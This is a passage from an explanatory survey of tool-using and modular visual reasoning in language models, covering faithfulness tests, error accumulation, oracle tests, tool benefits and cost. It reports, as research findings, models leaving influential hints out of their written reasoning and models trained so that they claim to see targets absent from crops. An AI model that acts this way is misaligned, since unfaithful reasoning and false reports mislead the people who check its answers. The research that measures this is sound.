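With a single model as backup, the tests raised CodeLlama's accuracy by only 0.4 points and CodeGemma's by 3.2. Most of the headline 11.4-point gain therefore came from avoiding crashes, which doesn't require detecting programs that are right by luck.

The tests can also guide training. Khan and colleagues had rewarded programs for right answers, which reinforced some that were right by luck. Panagopoulou and colleagues instead rewarded programs for their test scores, without using the known answers, and accuracy was 1.3 points higher on average.

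### Reasoning in prose

When a language model writes out its reasoning in prose, it can still see the question, so its answer need not depend on the written steps. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard tests: asking for the answer without reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. In the bakery problem, an experimenter could change 162 rolls to 172 in the written steps. A model that relies on those steps should then answer 12 bags. If it still answers 10, it may have ignored the steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

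Another test adds a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, its reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models often do this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. The dispute is partly about definitions, since reasoning that omits an influential hint is incomplete, but the steps it does include may still have helped to produce the answer.

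*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy on problems the model can't solve without it. Translating a problem into code for a solver avoids some of the uncertainty, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this isn't feasible for open-ended reasoning.

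Some VLMs crop and enlarge parts of an image as they reason, so experimenters can swap the crops the models receive. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the PyVision group) did this in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, using questions from V\*, the test of small details. They replaced each model's first crop with one that either showed the target or didn't, then checked whether the model's next statement matched the new crop.

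| Model | Claimed to see an absent target | Failed to see a visible target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (their own model) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes labeled the target as visible almost regardless of the crop. CodeV usually labeled it as not visible even when the crop was correct, although its training had rewarded zooming in on the right place. *CodeV* (2025) counts a correct answer as faithful if any of the crops shows the target. This measures where a model zoomed in, not whether it used the result. Even by that measure, *FaithEyes* (2026) reports that only about half of the samples include a crop of the target, even when the answer is correct.

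Zhao and colleagues suspect the training questions are the cause. If a model can answer without zooming in, it gets the reward whatever it does with the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false claims about crops without the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. *PyVision-RL* gave a bonus for every tool call in a correct attempt, and *FaithEyes* warns that such bonuses increase the number of calls without making the results more useful.

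The FaithTwI model trained on questions where a correct crop improved its chance of answering. It described 94.5% of the swapped crops correctly. A version trained without this selection or an added reward for answering directly when possible still reached 91.9%, but one that skipped the 1,000 worked examples at the start of training reached only 51.9%. Those examples, which included recovering from a crop that missed the target, seem to have mattered more than the selection. The experiment tested the model's statement after the first crop, so it doesn't show how often the crops affected final answers.

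### Finding the faulty step

Readers can find some errors in code without running it. *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a script for the question "Do both the people have the same gender?" The script crops the picture to the person with the highest detection score, asks for that person's gender twice and compares the two answers, so it never checks the other person.

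| What the reader sees | Errors a reader can find | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A program that calls pretrained models | faulty logic, wrong boxes or crops | why a model returned a wrong result |
| Jointly trained modules | a wrong layout | whether an odd output is a mistake or another module's work |
| Prose | a false statement | whether the statement affected the answer |
| Prose with crops | a crop of the wrong place | whether the model used the crop |

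Studies with human participants have mostly tested whether people can find false statements. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems and had 125 students look for the faulty step. Students found it 66.1% of the time in plain prose, 79.3% in interactive prose, 80.1% in an interactive code-like format and 85.2% in an interactive diagram. The code-like format was hardly better than interactive prose, so most of its advantage over plain prose probably came from features that both interactive formats had, such as colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem.

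The students also judged whether each solution was correct, and the best group was right 85.6% of the time. But nine out of ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%. The rate of finding the faulty step is therefore the better measure. It measures how readable the formats were, not how faithful, because the researchers planted the errors in the text themselves.

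*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents an interface for prose reasoning that marks wrong steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. Readers may struggle to identify such links themselves. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one earlier sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model write the next sentence again. They counted the removed sentence as influential if the new sentence had a different meaning from the original. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

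The test is hard because a sentence can change what comes next without adding information. In the published example, the model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the options contained that distance, but the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Levy and colleagues found that people with more education or experience of AI did no better. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, it was right only about 40% of the time.

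## When decomposition beats a single model

For people who just want the right answer, visible steps help only if they make that answer more likely. Steps can also make it less likely, because a system with five steps has five chances to go wrong. Splitting a question helps only when the steps are much easier than the whole question.

### How errors accumulate

Errors accumulate across modules just as they do in written reasoning. If all $n$ steps must succeed, independently and each with probability $p$, then

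$$P(\text{all succeed})=p^n$$

If $p$ is 0.95, a one-step system is right 95% of the time, a five-step system 77% and a ten-step system 60%.

Checking the steps slows this decline. Let $c$ be the probability that a check catches a wrong result, and $r$ the probability that a second attempt then gets it right. If the check never rejects a right result, each step succeeds with probability

$$p'=p+(1-p)\,c\,r$$

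Suppose the check catches 80% of mistakes. If second attempts succeed as often as first ones, $p'$ is 0.988. But a second attempt often repeats the mistake. For example, a detector that misses a "microwaveable mug" will miss it again unless the program changes the wording. If only 30% of second attempts succeed, $p'$ falls to 0.962, which removes most of the benefit.

| Steps | No checks | One retry, $r=0.95$ | One retry, $r=0.3$ |
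|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 5 | 77% | 94% | 82% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% | 68% |

Although mistakes that repeat across attempts are harmful, a multi-step system with the same average accuracy per step gets more questions right when its mistakes cluster in the same questions. Suppose each step always succeeds on sharp photographs, which are half the total, and succeeds 90% of the time on blurred ones. The average is 95% per step, but a ten-step system gets 67% of questions right, compared with 60% if each step succeeded 95% of the time on every photograph.

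Agents sometimes fail to recover from mistakes they notice. Cho and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify 1,000 of SpatialClaw's wrong answers. In some, the agent found an inconsistency but kept its early mistake or switched back and forth between conclusions. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often a second attempt works.

If a single model is right with probability $q$, the system with steps beats it only when

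$$p>q^{1/n}$$

Without checks, a five-step system needs about 90% accuracy per step to beat a single model that is right 60% of the time, and about 97% to beat one that is right 85% of the time. The formula somewhat overstates the accuracy needed, because some mistakes don't change the final answer. In the grid example, the circle detector responded weakly to the red square, but the answer was still right.

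### Perfect vision modules

An oracle test replaces a module's output with the correct output to measure how much error the module causes. Marsili and colleagues ran one on VADAR, their system that writes a function library before it answers, and on two earlier systems. The programs ran on CLEVR questions as usual, but used correct outputs from each scene's records in place of the vision models' outputs.

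| System | Accuracy with its own vision modules | Accuracy with perfect vision |
|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 42.6% |
| VisProg | 31.2% | 39.9% |
| VADAR | 53.6% | 83.0% |

Better vision could therefore add up to 29 points to VADAR's score without any change to its programs. VADAR still got the remaining 17% of questions wrong with perfect vision, so those errors came from the programs. In one published example, the question asked about "another" object, and the program failed to exclude the object it had started from. VADAR also often struggled with questions of five or more steps, as the formula for accumulating errors predicts. ViperGPT got 57% of answers wrong even with perfect vision, so better detectors alone could not have raised its score above 43%.

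The test doesn't show how much improving the programs would help when they run with the real vision modules. If a question has both a faulty program and a missed object, fixing only one may not help.

Marsili and colleagues compare VADAR's 83.0% with the best single model they tested, which scored 24 points lower, but VADAR received the true contents of each scene, while the single models had to work from the picture. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o the same records as text. The result does support the narrower claims that improving detectors and depth estimators is one way to improve such systems, and that training data for these models is easier to obtain than questions and answers about three-dimensional scenes.

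Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who are not the VisualCoding group, reported a more extreme result in *DeSpatial* (October 2026). They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open VLM, the true position, size and orientation of the annotated objects in each video. The model still had to choose the relevant objects and call tools for counting, measuring and finding directions. It scored 98.2% on 4,030 questions from VSI-Bench. On questions about object size, it scored 99.4% with the true values and 49.7% when vision models had to locate and measure the objects.

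This test was easier than VADAR's. The model had ready-made measuring tools, so it didn't have to write the calculations, and it answered only five types of question. The benchmark's answers also came from the same kind of annotations that the model received. Liu and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prove perception is the only limitation. They did not test route planning, room size or the order in which objects appear.

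Some perception errors come from joining modules. An outline of a chair may include patches of floor visible through the openings in its back. When a system combines the outline with a depth map, those patches become part of the chair and inflate its measured size. DeSpatial discards such detached patches and merges outlines that belong to one object. These single-frame corrections raised the score from 57.6% to 68.8% on a sample of 504 questions. To recognize an object across frames, DeSpatial merges observations that occupy the same space, but never two objects that a single frame shows to be distinct.

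### The same model with and without tools

Researchers use oracle tests to estimate what decomposition could achieve with better parts. They compare the same model with and without tools to find out whether decomposition helps with existing parts.

SpatialClaw raised Gemma 4's average score by 6.5 points, to 59.9%. Cho and colleagues found a smaller gain with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 57.3% to 60.4%. The Qwen model gained 16.4 points on DSI-Bench, a test of motion in videos, but its scores fell on several other benchmarks, including Omni3D (from 57.0% to 55.1%) and SpatialTree (from 65.1% to 60.0%).

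Gemma did worse with other sets of tools. It averaged 47.8% with an agent called pySpatial and 48.7% with SpaceTools, compared with 53.4% without tools. Cho and colleagues suggest that SpaceTools depends on the reinforcement learning it was designed for, which Gemma had not received.

Song and colleagues found similar differences between models when they gave AdaReasoner's tools to models that hadn't been trained with them. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks and the results for two of them. VSP tests planning on grids, and V\* tests finding small details.

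| Model | Average, without → with tools | VSP | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.6 → 74.8 | 55.6 → 71.4 | 74.9 → 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.8 → 62.8 | 39.1 → 45.0 | 80.1 → 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8 → 50.9 | 28.1 → 30.5 | 63.4 → 55.0 |

All three models improved at planning, where the tools included an exact path-finder, and all three became worse at finding small details, which V\* tests. GPT-5 gained on every other benchmark, but its tools can't explain all of these gains. Its score on jigsaw puzzles rose by 4.4 points although it made no tool calls, so the different prompt or chance must have been responsible. On V\*, it averaged 0.24 calls per question, so it used tools on at most a quarter of the questions.

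The trained AdaReasoner model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 76.5%, slightly more than GPT-5 with tools, but its training included several of the kinds of task it was tested on. On V\*, it scored 70.7%, well below the 80.1% that the larger Qwen model scored without tools.

The largest recent gains come from *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). *S-Agent 2.0* starts with a general coding agent, which gives a model a command line, files and a way to run code, and adds commands that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions, outline objects and measure them. The table compares this system with SpatialClaw on MMSI-Bench, which uses several images of a scene, and ReVSI, which uses videos.

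| System | Qwen3.8-27B, MMSI-Bench | Qwen3.8-27B, ReVSI | Gemini 3.8 Flash, MMSI-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent without the vision tools | 52.6 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 80.9 |
| S-Agent 2.0 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 74.1 | 90.5 |
| SpatialClaw's baseline without tools | 50.4 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 77.0 |
| SpatialClaw | 62.6 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 79.7 |

The tools in S-Agent 2.0 added 13.9 and 20.5 points for Qwen, and 11.2 and 9.6 points for Gemini. The baseline used the same coding agent, so the ability to run code doesn't explain these gains.

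GPT-6 scored 71.0 on MMSI-Bench and 84.2 on ReVSI without any tools. That is better than Qwen with tools and worse than Gemini with them. The differences between GPT-6 and Gemini with tools depend on the type of question:

| Type of question | GPT-6 without tools | Gemini 3.8 Flash in S-Agent 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a camera relative to an object (MMSI-Bench) | 58.1 | 89.5 |
| Absolute distance (ReVSI) | 72.5 | 88.2 |
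| Relative direction (ReVSI) | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| Measurement (MMSI-Bench) | 73.4 | 71.9 |
| Camera motion (MMSI-Bench) | 89.2 | 82.4 |

Tools helped a lot with distances in videos, but GPT-6 was slightly ahead on the measurement questions in MMSI-Bench, so "use tools for measuring" is too simple a rule.

### Correct readings that lead to wrong answers

A system can measure a scene correctly and still give the wrong answer. One MMSI-Bench question shows two pictures taken from a moving vehicle and asks which way the camera is moving. SpatialClaw correctly calculated that the camera had moved backward, by 11.6 metres. It then queried a separate session of the VLM, which inferred from the road markings that the vehicle was moving forward. SpatialClaw used this inference and answered "forward".

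Gong and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in SpatialClaw's records. Sometimes the model misreads a correct measurement, for example by reversing the direction of a rotation. At other times it ignores the measurement and relies on its impression of the picture. They designed three features of S-Agent 2.0 to prevent these failures.

- Each measurement comes with a sentence in ordinary language. For the vehicle, the tool reported that the camera had moved 10.85 metres backward, and the agent gave the right answer.
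- A scene memory stores every object under a name, so the model can ask for the distance between two objects without copying coordinates from one step to the next.
- The model can correct the memory. It can remove a false object, such as the reflected lamp in the living-room example, or add an imagined observer if the question asks what someone standing by the door would have on their left.

Removing these features one at a time shows how much each contributes.

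| Feature removed | Change on MMSI-Bench | Change on ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences explaining the measurements | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Scene memory | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Adding and removing objects | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Explaining the measurements in sentences mattered least, although Gong and colleagues emphasize misreading as the failure. When they added the same explained measurements to SpatialClaw, its scores rose by only 0.3 and 1.0 points. Editing the memory mattered most. It probably helps partly by letting the agent correct mistakes, since the agent removed objects in 21–40% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. But editing also lets the model represent imagined viewpoints, and the experiment doesn't separate the two uses.

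Researchers disagree about whether perception or the use of its results causes more errors. Liu and colleagues consider perception a major bottleneck, while Gong and colleagues say that failures rarely come from acquiring the evidence. The SpatialClaw paper supports both positions, with geometric reasoning identified in its error analysis as a leading cause and the largest share of errors attributed to perception in its list of limitations. Differences between the systems may explain some of this disagreement. SpatialClaw has to write many of its own geometric calculations, so it has more chances to misuse a correct measurement than a system with ready-made tools.

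### Perception Programs

Many vision tools return images, such as a depth estimator's map, in which brighter areas are closer. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5 Mini reads such a map by asking it to give the depth of each cell in a grid. It ordered the cells roughly correctly from near to far on a three-by-three grid, but on finer grids its order soon had almost no relation to the correct one.

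Their remedy, called Perception Programs, is a fixed procedure that turns the tool's output into text before the model receives it. For a depth map, the procedure divides the picture into cells and lists each cell's position and its lowest and highest closeness values. It also compares neighbouring cells. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average closeness of two cells and $\tau$ is a small margin, it adds the line "A in front of B" when

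$$\mu_A>\mu_B+\tau$$

For example, with a margin of 0.1, the text would include that line if the averages were 0.71 and 0.42, but no comparison if they were 0.71 and 0.66.

The table gives GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on six kinds of task, most of them from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception.

| Task | No tool | Tool output as images | Tool output as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view reasoning | 41.4% | 45.1% | 86.5% |
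| Relative depth | 52.4% | 65.1% | 81.5% |
| Matching points between two views | 76.7% | 75.6% | 94.2% |
| Jigsaw | 76.0% | 66.0% | 91.3% |
| Locating objects | 58.2% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Matching similar parts of different objects | 53.2% | 53.2% | 64.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with text on all six tasks. On multi-view reasoning, image output lowered its accuracy from 48.1% to 33.8%, while text raised it to 63.9%. So a model can do worse with a tool than without one, even when the tool's output contains useful information.

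Sometimes, though, the conversion leaves the model much less to work out. In the jigsaw task, the text scores how well the edges of each candidate piece match the picture, so the model only has to pick the piece with the higher scores. The image version showed the two completed pictures without scores. For matching points between two views, a simple procedure that followed the tool's matches without a language model did about as well as GPT-5 Mini with the text. Janjua and colleagues also chose the right tool for each task in advance, whereas an agent would have to choose the tool itself.

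These gains are far larger than the one-point effect of adding explained measurements to SpatialClaw. SpatialClaw could already print its measurements as numbers, so adding explanations only turned numbers into sentences. Most of the benefit may come from replacing pictures with text, and only a little from better wording. The method can't correct the tool's errors, so if the depth estimate is wrong, the text will be wrong too.

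### Cost and running time

A single model can answer after processing the question and images once. A system with tools usually needs several calls to a language model, and its vision models also take time. VADAR took 42 seconds per question, with 6.5 spent writing the program and 35.7 running it, so writing the program faster would have saved little time.

On ReVSI, Gemini in S-Agent 2.0 issued about 12 perception commands and opened about 15 images per question on average. The agent can combine some of these actions, so they don't necessarily amount to 27 model calls, but they still require much more work than a direct answer. SpatialClaw also runs its vision models on separate servers.

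Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on the gain. If using tools costs $k$ times as much as a direct answer and raises accuracy by $g$, the extra cost of each additional correct answer, measured in direct answers, is

$$\frac{k-1}{g}$$

If answering with tools costs ten times as much as answering directly, Qwen's 13.9-point gain on MMSI-Bench means that each additional correct answer costs as much as 65 direct answers. For SpatialClaw's 7.0-point gain with Gemini, the figure is 129. GPT-5 was less accurate with tools on V\*, so any money spent on them there was wasted.

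Developers can reduce the computation that decomposition requires. Perception Programs need no extra calls to the language model, and with GPT-5 Mini they used fewer tokens on average than Visual Sketchpad. Developers can also distil a slow system into a single model, as Hu and colleagues did with visual programs in 2023.

### Will stronger models make modules unnecessary?

The case for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

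1. Single models are improving at the tasks that modules do for them.
2. As a model improves, the same tools add less to its accuracy.
3. Tools cost time and money, and they introduce errors of their own.
4. A sufficiently strong model will therefore do better without them.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. In the results that Gong and colleagues collected, GPT-5.4 scored 41.9 on MMSI-Bench without tools, GPT-5.6 scored 53.2 and GPT-6 scored 71.0. On ReVSI, the same models scored 54.0, 72.0 and 84.2. GPT-6 alone does better than many systems that combine a weaker model with tools.

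Support for the second premise depends on how one measures the benefit. On ReVSI, SpatialClaw added 13.2 points for Qwen and only 2.7 for the stronger Gemini. S-Agent 2.0 added 20.5 and 9.6 points, respectively. Because a model that already scores 81 has less room to improve than one that scores 62, the table gives each gain as a share of the points the model was missing without tools.

| System and benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
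|---|---|---|
| SpatialClaw, ReVSI | 34% | 12% |
| SpatialClaw, MMSI-Bench | 25% | 18% |
| S-Agent 2.0, ReVSI | 54% | 50% |
| S-Agent 2.0, MMSI-Bench | 29% | 30% |

By this measure, SpatialClaw was less useful for the stronger model, while S-Agent 2.0 was about equally useful for both, so the decline seems to depend on how the tools are built. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differ in more than strength.

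The third premise is true, as the losses on V\* and Omni3D show, but it supports the conclusion only if the harm from tools eventually exceeds their benefit. The best reason to doubt that it will is that stronger models also use tools better. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had almost the same average without tools, but with AdaReasoner's tools GPT-5 gained 6.3 points on average and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 5.9. In the earlier formula, progress raises both $p$, the reliability of each step, and $q$, the accuracy of a direct answer. The modules can improve too, and the oracle tests suggest that better perception would help a great deal.

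This reply is stronger for some modules than for others. An interpreter can do calculations too long to write out in prose, and a search engine can supply facts newer than the model's training data. Improving the model's visual skills doesn't replace either. The case for a separate depth estimator is weaker because it is itself a trained network, and a larger network could learn to do the same job. *SpatialCLI* (2026) already moves in this direction. Liu and colleagues describe a system that learns to use spatial tools and then builds the resulting abilities into the model itself.

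The most informative test would compare the strongest available model with and without the same tools. Gong and colleagues did not report results for GPT-6 with their tools, so their comparison shows that a weaker model with tools can beat a stronger one without them, but not whether the tools would also improve the stronger model.
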